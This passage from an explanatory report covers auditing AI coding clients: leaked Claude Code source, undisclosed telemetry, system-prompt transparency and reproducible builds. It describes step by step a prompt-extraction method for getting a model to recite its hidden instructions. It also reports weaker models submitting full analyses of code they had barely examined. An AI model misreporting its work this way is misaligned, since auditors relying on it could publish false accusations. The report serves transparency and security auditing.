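Anthropic lost some trust over the episode. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code in the office from July 10, citing "back-door risks" in a notice (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*). China also publicly warned of alleged security backdoors in the program (Hale, 2026, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*). The code that Thereallo published sends at most three bits about the configuration of the user's machine, without the user's knowledge, but it is not a backdoor, because it gives nobody access to the machine.

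### What the accidental source release let outsiders check

Three months earlier, outsiders had been able to read Claude Code's original source because version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links each part of a minified bundle to the code it came from. *Inside Claude Code* puts the exposed source at more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. AkitaOnRails (2026) explains that such maps contain the full source, but Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this one pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Developers had copied the code widely by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

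Because the names and comments were intact, outsiders could read in a morning code that might otherwise have taken weeks. But a feature in the source code may not run for users. The build process can remove it from the public program, a check can limit it to Anthropic's staff, and a remote flag can keep it off. Alex Kim, an independent developer who went through the code on March 31, noted many of these conditions.

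| Feature in the source | What it does | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration detector | Looks for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks" in prompts | Apparently all users |
| Decoy tools | Asks the server to add fake tools to the prompt, to spoil the data of anyone copying the traffic to train a model | Users of the command-line client with direct Anthropic access, if a build flag and a remote flag are both on |
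| Client attestation | Adds a computed code that identifies the official client to the server | Users of builds with the feature compiled in, unless Anthropic or the user turns off the header |
| Undercover mode | Tells the model to leave out Anthropic's codenames and the name "Claude Code" | Anthropic staff |
| Connector-text summaries | Replaces the model's text between tool calls with a summary | Anthropic staff |
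| KAIROS | Runs an agent in the background | Unreleased |

Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes undercover mode as making code in public repositories look entirely human-written, but does not mention that ordinary users never had the feature. Kim reports that the public build strips it out, as does finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*. The objection that Anthropic's employees could contribute AI-written code to open-source projects without a label still stands. But an auditor who wants to know what users run has to check the shipped bundle as well as the source.

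The frustration detector is a better example of undisclosed measurement. According to Scientific American, the code appears to log that a user expressed negativity, and Kim told the magazine that this is just a measure of product health. Anthropic promises that its usage metrics exclude prompts, code and file paths, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A yes-or-no flag derived from a prompt doesn't break that promise if it is read literally, but few users would guess from it that the client checks for swearing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organization, told the magazine that how a company uses such a signal is a separate question. An auditor can't determine that use by reading the client's code.

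Other readers used the source for simple searches that would have been slower in the minified bundle. For *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched it for other companies' names and found more than 120 across six parts of the program. Claude Code displays the output of some companies' tools more tidily, and it can fetch some companies' documentation without the user supplying the address.

The source soon went out of date. Kim's findings don't include the date marker, which fits Clubic's report that the marker was added in April. Someone who relied on the March source to describe the June client would have missed it.

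### How far AI lowers the cost

AI models can now do much of this reading. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two small native programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study. One program used a custom network protocol and the other managed encrypted files. The models used a standard decompiler and, like the people, could not run the programs. The researchers scored each written analysis out of seven for understanding, and compared the models with the ten people who had scored the most points per minute on each program.

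| | Protocol program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people, average score | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| People's average time | 75 minutes | 47 minutes |
| The three models' average time | 10.5 minutes | 11 minutes |

The three strongest models matched the best people and were 7.2 times faster on one program and 4.2 times faster on the other. Running Kimi K3 takes server hardware, but anyone can download it, so an auditor doesn't have to depend on a model from the company under audit.

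The weaker models sometimes submitted full analyses of code they had barely looked at. In 17 runs, a model scored no points, and in about 70 percent of those it had made at most two useful requests to the decompiler. An auditor who published such an analysis could accuse a vendor of behavior that doesn't exist. Every finding from a model should therefore come with the code behind it, which a person can check much faster than they could find it.

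Client programs are also much larger than these two. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and measured whether each would fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. A window of a million tokens (word fragments) was too small for 1.9 percent of the Linux system programs and 39.1 percent of the Windows applications. The sample didn't include programs built on frameworks such as Electron, which packages JavaScript as a desktop application, so we can't infer much about Cursor from it. Assuming roughly ten tokens a line, Claude Code's 512,000 lines would come to about five million tokens. A model can search a program that size in pieces, but it could miss a connection between two distant functions.

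There is less evidence for programs whose developers have tried to stop others from reading the code. None of the 246 papers in *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* has undoing code protection as its main task. The survey covers only native programs and concludes that AI complements conventional analysis rather than replacing it. For most auditors, AI may save the most work in comparing versions, because a model only has to read what changed. That would make it realistic to check every release, which few people would do by hand.

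### Limits of reading the client

Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.246 on August 26, 2026, to 2.1.322 on November 12, according to the handbook, or about one step a day. By the time a two-week audit is finished, most users have replaced the version it describes. A promised fix is also little guide to what the next version will contain. On July 1, the day Anthropic promised to remove the date marker, it also shipped the 60-second timer, by Alders' account. Malwarebytes advises organizations to record the hash and version of each client they use and to review updates before installing them. Auditors should also keep the files, since a vendor can withdraw an old version.

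Remote configuration, which switched off Grok Build's uploads, also limits this method. An auditor can list what the client would do for each value of a flag, but can't tell from the file which value applies. Turning off telemetry in Claude Code also stops the client from evaluating feature flags, according to the handbook, so an auditor who tests with telemetry off may be testing different features from those most users have.

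An auditor who reads the client program cannot see the logic that runs on the server. For the decoy tools, the client only adds a field to its request, and the server chooses and inserts the fake tools. Thereallo could show exactly how the client encoded the date marker's three bits, but could only presume that Anthropic's servers decoded them. The client's code does not show whether Anthropic blocked accounts because of the marker, kept the results, or ignored them.

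Reading cannot prove in general that a large program never does something, either. No procedure can settle every question about what an arbitrary program will do, and one short function is easy to overlook among half a million lines. A careful reading that finds nothing is better evidence than a few clean captures, particularly for behavior with rare triggers, but it doesn't give a numerical bound as the 3/*n* rule does for repeated tests.

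### What researchers may lawfully do

Vendors' terms usually forbid this kind of reading. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms both ban reverse engineering, except where the law overrides the ban. US courts have enforced such clauses. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a license term against reverse engineering even though copyright law might have permitted the copying as fair use. A researcher is probably more likely to lose their account than to lose a lawsuit, but losing the account would end any testing that requires one.

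Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) separately forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Breaking real encryption on a program probably counts as circumvention, but formatting minified JavaScript probably doesn't, because the user already has access to the text. Decoding Claude Code's XOR-encoded lists falls somewhere in between, because the lists are encoded but the key is in the same file.

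Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from this rule. The current exemption for security research runs until October 2027. It covers good-faith research, conducted in an environment designed to avoid harm, on a lawfully acquired device or on a computer whose owner has agreed. The research must aim to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". Investigating whether a client leaks passwords easily fits that description, but checking whether its telemetry matches the documentation may not, because an undisclosed metric isn't obviously a security flaw. The exemption also offers no defense against claims under other laws.

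In the same 2024 round, the Librarian refused a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, had concluded that the main obstacles for these researchers were terms of service, account suspensions and other controls on vendor-hosted services, not section 1201. The refusal did not make such research illegal, and an exemption would not have removed the contractual bans, but researchers did not get the legal assurance they had asked for.

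US computer crime law mainly concerns access to other people's computers, so it is less of a worry for someone who reads a file on their own disk. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, though this doesn't stop companies from suing. Federal trade secret law expressly excludes reverse engineering from the improper ways to learn a secret. Leaked source code is riskier, because people who know a secret came out by mistake can be liable for using or disclosing it.

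Publishing recovered code creates a separate copyright problem. Axios, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic sent a takedown notice after outside developers reverse-engineered an earlier version of Claude Code. A researcher who describes a function and quotes a few lines, as Thereallo did, is in a much stronger legal position than one who reposts the whole program.

The EU's Software Directive protects some research from license restrictions. Under article 5(3), a lawful user may observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as the license allows. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes this right away. The right clearly covers running a client with planted canaries and watching what it does.

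Article 6 allows decompiling only if it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with the original, and it restricts sharing the results for any other purpose, so it offers little help to an auditor who wants to publish an undocumented behavior. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice also allowed lawful purchasers to decompile a program to correct errors, subject to any terms in the contract, but a marker that works as its developers intended would be hard to call an error. It is unclear how these rules apply to JavaScript. A user who opens a bundle in a text editor is arguably just displaying it under article 5(3), but a vendor could argue that reformatting the code and renaming its identifiers amounts to the translation that article 6 restricts.

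Researchers have asked vendors to fill these gaps with safe harbors, promises not to punish good-faith research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two such promises, one not to sue researchers and one not to suspend their accounts. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a model text in which a company agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized. Both proposals are voluntary for vendors.

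The vendors' existing commitments fit client audits poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI promise legal protection to people who follow their vulnerability disclosure policies, but those policies mainly cover security flaws. Both companies have also signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories, under certain conditions, not to retaliate against independent evaluators who publish their findings. That commitment covers people who evaluate models for serious risks. A researcher who takes apart a client and finds an undisclosed marker could have no protection under these commitments, unless the marker also counts as a vulnerability.

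## Publishing system prompts and client source code

An auditor who reverse-engineers a client may breach the vendor's terms and has to redo much of the work for the next release. A vendor can remove both problems by publishing its prompts and source code, and several now do so, at least in part. The auditor still has to check that the published material is complete and that the product uses it.

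### What vendors publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024 and logs later changes to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight AI companies, of which only Anthropic and xAI were publishing the system prompts of their leading models in November 2025.

xAI started after an incident. On May 14, 2025, someone got around the company's review process and changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, which then began to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by putting its prompts on GitHub. Neowin called this a first for a frontier AI company, but Anthropic had been publishing prompts for nine months.

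xAI also promised to keep the files up to date. But on September 23, 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI gave November 18, 2025, as the date of the last change. The company had released Grok 4.5 in between. The prompts could have stayed the same for ten months, but more likely the public copy is out of date.

Several vendors publish the source code of their clients, which usually contains the client's own prompts.

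| Vendor | Public text or code | License | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for each current chat model | None (documentation pages) | Revised November 2026 |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok chat app and the Grok bot on X | AGPL 3.0 | Unchanged from November 2025 to September 2026 |
| xAI | Grok Build client | Apache 2.0 | Updated September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Codex command-line client | Apache 2.0 | Developed in public |
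| Google | Gemini CLI client | Apache 2.0 | Released June 2025 |
| Microsoft | Copilot Chat extension for the editor VS Code | MIT | Released June 2025 |

These open licenses let an auditor read, change and build the code, which avoids most of the legal problems with decompiling a closed client. The AGPL also requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to share the changes. None of the licenses requires the vendor to run the version it published.

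OpenAI lists Codex's editor extension and web version as closed, but they run on the same harness as the command-line client, whose code is public, according to *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026). An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about the closed products from the public code, but not which release of the harness they contain or what the code around it does.

### What the published text leaves out

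Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). Even for the chat apps, it publishes only part of what the model reads. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic added this warning to the page between October 27 and November 29, 2026.

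Tool descriptions, which can contain instructions just as the system prompt does, are a large part of what is missing. Zechner found that Claude Code's description of its search tool forbids the model from running the usual search programs from the command line. An auditor who read only the main prompt would miss this rule. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas counted 55 tools in Anthropic's design product, in addition to a 30,240-character prompt.

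Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) names six reminders that the company may send to the model when a classifier fires or another condition is met, including `cyber_warning`, `ip_reminder` and `ethics_reminder`. It does not give their wording or say what triggers most of them. A year earlier, the prompts that Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mentioned only a reminder for long conversations. An outsider can't tell whether the other five are new or whether Anthropic previously left them out of the published prompts.

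According to the Opus 5 prompt, safeguards redirect some requests from the stronger Fable models to Opus 5, in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. An auditor who selects Fable and asks about a sensitive topic may therefore extract the Opus prompt and wrongly report a mismatch.

*How Claude Code actually works*, a study of the client's code and traffic, found that Claude Code adds a line at the top of the system prompt with the client's version and how the user started the client. A remote flag controls this line, which the study calls a billing header. For users who log in with a subscription, the server rejects any request whose prompt does not identify the model in one of three set sentences.

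Vendors also run experiments that give some users a different prompt. In March 2026, a Claude Code user noticed that plan mode, which outlines a change before the agent makes it, had started producing terse bullet lists. The user traced this to instructions that capped plans at 40 lines and forbade a section on context. A Claude Code engineer explained that Anthropic was testing shorter plans on thousands of users to see whether they would hit usage limits less often, and that this user had the strictest variant. Because of the test, two auditors who correctly captured Claude Code's prompt that week could have published different texts.

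Experiments can mislead the vendor's own staff, too. In a post about a bug that made Claude Code forgetful, Anthropic wrote that two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce. One hid it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public builds.

Open source code does not fully close these gaps. The Codex repository, for example, does not contain the system message that OpenAI's server adds. xAI has done better, as its public files included the text it puts before requests to Grok models through its API. *codex-api* (2025), a copy of part of the Codex repository, shows that in December 2025 OpenAI added a way to fetch model information from the server, then let model information override the client's built-in instructions. If OpenAI uses this route, users may get a different prompt from the one in the repository.

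### Comparing a published prompt with the one in use

If the client assembles the prompt, an auditor can capture it in the outgoing request. Zechner sent "hello" to Claude Code and saved the resulting request, which contained the system prompt, the tool descriptions and whatever the client had added to the user's message. Claude Code's own conversation logs leave out the system prompt and the tool descriptions. A web app may expose its prompt in the same way. Valiukas read Claude Design's prompt in an ordinary browser's network log.

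The auditor then prepares the two texts for comparison with a diff program. Anthropic's published prompts contain the placeholder `{{currentDateTime}}` where the app inserts the date, so the auditor puts the same placeholder in the captured text to keep the diff from reporting a change every day. Any line that appears only in the capture may have been omitted from the published text. If a line appears only in the published text, it may belong to another feature, account type or experiment, so the auditor has to repeat the capture under other conditions before calling it a mismatch.

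If the server adds the prompt, the auditor has to get the model to repeat it, which is called prompt extraction. The auditor opens a fresh conversation with web search and memory turned off, asks for the exact text, and then asks for it in pieces, such as the sentence that follows a given phrase. The auditor repeats this many times with different wordings and keeps only the passages that come back word for word.

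A single recital of a system prompt is weak evidence because the model generates it like any other answer. It may paraphrase, merge two passages or invent plausible text. Word-for-word agreement between recitals over several hundred words makes invention unlikely, but it does not prove that the text came from the prompt. In July 2025, one user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt, while another seemed to get it to recite one. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison suggested that in the first case the interface may have failed to display a prompt full of formatting tags, and in the second the model may have found the regular Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Publishing a prompt therefore makes later extractions harder to trust, since the model can find the public copy online or may have seen it in training.

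A behavioral test can help verify a published prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent the same request and got almost the same opening sentence, including the axolotl. The model is unlikely to have produced that without the published passage, whether from the prompt or from training. An odd example in a published prompt therefore works much like a canary in a file, but it can confirm only the passage that contains it and cannot show whether there is unpublished text elsewhere.

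The same release probably also left out some instructions. Anthropic had removed all mention of the tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, but Fable 5.1 still described detailed rules for using it. When Willison asked where the rules came from, the model replied that the app adds blocks of instructions for particular features after the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but Anthropic later said that it uses unpublished versions of the prompt, which makes this account more believable.

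The clearest mismatch on record between published and actual prompts involves Grok. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic tropes, xAI partly blamed a line in its prompt that read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the line. The comparison required no prompt extraction because both texts came from xAI. The company was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the omission may have been carelessness, but anyone relying on the public files would have missed the instruction that xAI partly blamed.

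Analysts sometimes use the same name for different texts. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses an extracted copy from a public collection, while Willison used Anthropic's official page. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes the earlier Fable 5 copy in that collection as the full product prompt, including the memory and tool instructions that Anthropic leaves out of its official page. That is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the copy is complete.

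### The public histories of Claude Code's prompts

Anthropic publishes system prompts only for its chat apps, but outsiders have collected those of Claude Code. Zechner's *cchistory* site, as described in August 2025, checked for a new release every 30 minutes, captured its prompt and let visitors compare any two versions. Old versions of the client shut down when they detect that they are out of date, so Zechner's program removes that check from the code. The captures therefore come from a slightly altered client, though there is no sign that this changes the prompt.

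Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) extracts the prompts from Claude Code's program file without running it. By June 22, 2026, Piebald, a software company, had a change log covering 216 versions and a list of more than 500 separate pieces of prompt text. The list is long because Claude Code has separate prompts for its helper agents, its tool descriptions and small jobs such as writing titles. The two longest agent prompts on the list, which total more than 16,000 tokens, are instructions for a model on how to monitor the agent's actions and which ones to block.

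Piebald extracts its texts directly from the Claude Code program, which contains every piece, but settings and flags decide which pieces a given user's session includes. Its promise that the texts are exactly what Claude Code uses is therefore a little too strong. Piebald's list grew from 350 pieces to 515 in June 2026, when the company extended its coverage, so the earlier list had evidently left out a lot. A capture shows a complete prompt, but only for one machine and account, and it can miss conditional text such as the hidden date marker.

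Together, the two histories let outsiders check the vendor's claims about its prompts. In 2026, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the company had cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt because its newer models work better with fewer instructions, The Decoder reported. An auditor can measure the size of that cut after deciding which of the 500-odd pieces count as "the system prompt" and which model to select.

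### The Grok Build source release

SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code on July 15, 2026, three days after cereblab exposed the uploads. According to Gergely, OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly needled Musk about the uploads, and Musk promised within hours to release the code.

Excluding blank lines and comments, Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust, about 3 percent of them from outside projects. Codex has 950,933. Few users will read that much code, and Willison had Claude Code search the repository for interesting parts. The repository contained the main prompt and the prompt for helper agents in plain text. Oddly, only the helper agents' prompt tells the model not to reveal its instructions.

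The published source also contained traces of the upload code. One file could still send data to Google's storage service, but the function for uploading a session's state only returned a fixed error. Yet Gergely reports that the upload code stayed in the client through later updates. The two accounts may describe different functions or different versions. If they describe the same function and version, the published source is not what users were running. Reading the source can't show whether it matches what they ran.

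The company published the code as a single commit (one recorded change) with no earlier history. Outsiders could not see who had added the uploads, when, or with what explanation, or what the company had deleted just before publishing. Auditors can partly work around this because the 0.2.93 program contains the names of many of its source files, including several in a component called `xai-data-collector`. They can search the published code for each name, and a missing name points to a file that the company removed, renamed or kept back.

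Codex's development history can reveal behavior that a single commit does not show. *Agent IDE*, another copy of the Codex code, includes a change from January 2, 2026, in which an OpenAI engineer stopped the client from refreshing its model data when the user had that feature disabled. According to the accompanying note, the client had been doing so until then. This was a minor but clear case of undocumented behavior, and anyone could read about it the same day.

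Later updates to Grok Build did not have to include that kind of detail. According to *Grok Build*, SpaceXAI's introduction to the repository, the company develops the program in an internal repository and periodically copies it to the public one. A file records which internal version each copy came from. Outsiders can use this record to tell copies apart, but they cannot check a copy against the internal version because they have no access to the internal repository. The company accepts no outside contributions.

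The published code also worked somewhat differently from the internal version. The engineer Elliot Arledge found that its tests failed to compile, with more than 190 errors, because the company uses a different build system internally. After Arledge repaired them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. Gergely attributes these problems to haste, which seems right. But users can now build the client themselves and connect it to a model on their own hardware, which protects them better than any promise about uploads.

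### The dispute over secrecy

One argument for secrecy is that publication helps people abuse the product. If Anthropic published the exact conditions for its `cyber_warning`, an attacker could reword a request until it no longer triggered the warning. Publishing the wording of the reminders would also make them easier to forge, and Anthropic already warns the model in the Opus 5 prompt that users may add text and attribute it to Anthropic. These are fair reasons for withholding triggers and perhaps wording, but not for hiding that a reminder exists. Anthropic publishes the reminders' names, which is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves outsiders unable to check Anthropic's promise that reminders never loosen the model's restrictions.

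Vendors can make a similar but less convincing security argument about client code, since attackers who read it may find flaws to exploit. Anyone who installs a client already has the program file, and AI models have made such files much easier to read. Keeping the source closed therefore hinders a determined attacker less than it hinders a volunteer auditor who wants to comply with the license.

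Copying is a real concern. Valiukas claims that users can get most of Claude Design's results from Claude Code by writing detailed enough instructions. Grok Build contains tools that SpaceXAI adapted from Codex and OpenCode, an open-source agent. But SpaceXAI credited both projects and, as far as Willison could tell, complied with their licenses, and OpenAI has kept Codex open. Competitors can copy prompts from captured traffic, so secrecy mostly protects text that never leaves the server.

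The trade secret argument has the same limit. US law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. A vendor can hardly claim to have done so for a prompt that every customer's computer sends out in readable form. It has a better case for a prompt that stays on its servers, but it can still show that prompt to a regulator without publishing it. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to include the system prompt in their report on each model.

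One argument for publishing system prompts is that users have a right to see what a company asks its model to do. Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave this reason, in a since-deleted post, for leaving Grok's prompts unprotected. Outsiders also need to read a system prompt when a developer relies on it for safety. In its safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes some regressions in how the models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that changes to the chat app's system prompt largely fixed them. Developers who use the models through the API need to know about these changes too, because Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply there.

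However, an incomplete publication can mislead people more than publishing nothing. A reader who finds no rule on a subject in the published prompt may conclude that none exists, when it is actually in a tool description or a reminder. Vendors can best address this by stating what they have left out, as Anthropic started doing in late 2026. After the July 2025 mismatch, Willison also suggested that xAI update its public files automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would end the delays and errors of copying by hand, though users would still have to trust that the automatic copy includes everything.

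## Checking that the shipped program was built from the published source

In *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), SpaceXAI told users they could "read the source to see exactly how it works". This is true for people who compile the client themselves. But most people download a ready-made program, and they can't tell from the published code alone whether SpaceXAI built that program from it.

*Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026), an essay on yage.ai, reports that the official 0.2.102 program for macOS lists its source as commit `ab5ebf69acec`, which is not in the public repository. The repository records a different internal version. The mismatch is probably innocent, since the public code is only a periodic copy of SpaceXAI's internal code. The public repository also lacks the commit behind 0.2.93, the version that uploaded whole repositories.

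### Making a build repeatable

An outsider can check this by compiling the published source and comparing the result with the shipped program. The two usually differ even when the vendor is honest, because compiling the same code twice tends to produce slightly different files. Reproducible builds avoid this problem. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy.

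The vendor first has to lock the source commit, the compiler and the exact version of every outside library. Debian, a Linux distribution, records each package's build environment in a `.buildinfo` file so that others can recreate it.

The vendor then removes whatever else varies between machines. Levsen's list of common causes starts with timestamps, which many tools write into their output. Setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` gives those tools a fixed date to use instead. File paths can also end up in the output. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for attested servers, gives the example of `__FILE__`, a macro that records the full path of a source file. Code that uses it compiles to different bytes in `/home/anna` and `/home/ben`, so everyone has to build in a folder with the same path. File systems may list a folder's contents in any order, so the build has to sort them.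 Archives need fixed dates and owners for the files inside them.

Some builds also pick up random values. Codex and Grok Build are both written in Rust, where the order of items in a common data structure changes from run to run. Reproducible Builds (2025), a project that promotes the practice, lists eight packages with this problem among a single month's fixes.

Finally, someone independent of the vendor compiles the program on their own machine and compares its hash with that of the official program. The official program usually carries the vendor's digital signature, which nobody else can produce, so they first remove the signature from the official file or copy it onto the rebuilt one. If the hashes match, the two programs are identical, and an auditor can read the source instead of reverse-engineering the program. If they don't, a free tool called diffoscope unpacks both files and shows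 where they differ.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds a stricter requirement. A program is verifiable only if an outsider can work out from the shipped file which source and environment produced it.

### A trial on Grok Build

An auditor checking Grok Build 0.2.102 would first get the program's commit, but that commit isn't public. The auditor could still try the nearest public version. SpaceXAI has fixed some of the build inputs. One file pins the version of the Rust compiler, and a tool called DotSlash fetches the helper programs. The auditor would then run `cargo build -p xai-grok-pager-bin --release`, which produces a program named `xai-grok-pager`. The official program is named `grok`, but a file's name doesn't affect its hash. Finally, the auditor would strip the signature from the official program and compare the two.

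The hashes would almost certainly differ, because the two programs come from different commits and SpaceXAI uses a different build system internally. diffoscope would probably report differences throughout the file, and the auditor could easily miss an upload function among them. The mismatch wouldn't be evidence of wrongdoing by the company, but the auditor couldn't reassure users either.

SpaceXAI could fix most of this without publishing more code by building each official release from a labeled public commit and publishing the complete build instructions. According to the yage.ai essay, the repository had neither the labels nor the instructions in July 2026. Until SpaceXAI does both, findings from a self-compiled Grok Build can't be assumed to apply to the official one, even if both have the same version number.

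### How far other projects have got

Debian shows that reproducible builds can work for tens of thousands of programs. In May 2026, Levsen reported that independent rebuilds matched 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's next release, and 98.3 percent of the packages that run on any processor. Those rebuilds copy Debian's own build environment. Reproducible Builds also runs stricter tests that deliberately vary the environment, and 95.4 percent of the packages for 64-bit PCs passed them. Levsen calls getting to 100 percent "a political decision and nothing technical". Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that, also in May, Debian began to hold back new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible.

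Other software collections are far less reproducible. *No Snake Oil* (2026) covers 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. According to the summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), two automated tools rebuilt them, and only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of the results were identical to the published files. Many of the differences are harmless. When the researchers ignored known kinds of differences, 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds from equivalent source counted as equivalent. This is useful, but it requires someone to decide which differences are harmless, while a plain comparison of hashes does not.

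Rebuilding also gets harder with time. In another study from the same summary, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app catalog F-Droid had once reproduced. Of these, 83 percent still compiled, and 94 percent of those still matched, so about 78 percent could be reproduced again. Missing libraries caused most of the failures to compile. An auditor who might need to check an old client later should keep copies of its libraries and compiler as well as the program.

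The encrypted messenger Signal publishes a script that compares its official Android app with one the user has compiled. In 2025 the comparison broke because Google's Play Store had started adding attributes to some of the app's files. The script already skipped the signature, which has to differ, but Signal developer Greyson Parrelli wrote that it couldn't just skip these files too and would need a more complicated comparison. So a distributor's changes can make the check fail even if the developer does everything right.

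Few users will ever rebuild a program themselves. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that users gain nothing from reproducible builds until independent parties rebuild the software and installers act on the results, and that very few such parties exist. Debian users can at least try making installation depend on those results. The Reproducible Builds project describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, which sets up a Debian system to install only packages that others have reproduced.

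### Signed records of the build

If outsiders can't rebuild a program, its build system can still provide evidence of how it was made. This evidence, called provenance, records which source and build system produced the program. An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far such records can be trusted. In version 1.0, the lowest build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing key.

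Many open-source projects sign through Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to guard a long-lived key. npm's *Generating provenance statements* explains how this works for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The build service gives Sigstore a token that identifies the build job. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate with that information, the job signs its provenance statement, and a public log records the signed statement. GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* lists the checks that npm then makes. The package's name, version and hash must match the signed statement, and the repository listed in the package must match the one in the certificate.

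OpenAI publishes such records for Codex. *Pinned Codex CLI runtime for the Python SDK*, a page on the Python registry, has one for each file of version 0.131.0a9. A user who downloads the Windows ARM file can hash it, find the same hash in the record, and see that the file came from commit `b5386206` through a workflow (an automated script) called `rust-release.yml`. The user can then read the source at that commit, which Grok Build users can't do. But the record only shows which workflow published the file. The user has to open the workflow to see whether it also compiled the file.

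Codex's npm package has carried provenance since September 2025, according to OpenAI's release note. OpenAI later added Sigstore signatures to the Linux programs. However, according to OpenAI's instructions, the standalone installer downloads from the company's own server by default, so its users would have to check for themselves that they got the same program. OpenAI does not appear to publish instructions for rebuilding the program bit for bit.

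When GitHub (2023) announced npm provenance, it restricted the feature to packages with public source, which excludes Claude Code. Anthropic instead relies on a signed list of hashes. The macOS and Windows programs are also signed individually, but the Linux programs are not. These signatures tie a program to Anthropic but not to any particular source code. They also would not reveal whether Anthropic had signed a second list for an altered program and sent both to one customer.

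### Public logs of releases

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of releases in which outsiders can detect a removed or altered entry. Most logs arrange the entries in a tree of hashes. The log hashes each release, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. Changing any release changes this final hash, called the root.

To prove that the third of four releases is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄, the hash of the fourth, and *h*₁₂, the joint hash of the first two. The user already has the third release, so they can compute *h*₃ and then:

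root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

If the result equals the published root, the release is in the log. A forger would need to find a different program that leads to the same root, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that with a modern hash function.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of releases that fit. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one release among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. One of the Codex files above has entry number 1,513,926,174 in Sigstore's log, and a single tree of that size would need only 31 hashes per proof. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

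A vendor might want to give one user an altered client, perhaps because a court or an intelligence agency has ordered it. If the user's installer refuses any program without proof that it is in the log, the vendor has to log the altered version. Anyone watching the log can then see an entry that matches no announced release and ask the vendor about it, although they can't tell from the hash what the program does or who received it. If the client has a new version every day and separate files for eight platforms, someone would have to check the entries against the releases carefully.

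The operator could try to hide the entry by showing that one user a different log. That log would have a different root, so users can detect this by comparing roots or by requiring independent witnesses to sign each one. These protections work only if the installer requires a proof. npm users must run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, to verify provenance, and probably few of them do.

### Testing the measures on real attacks

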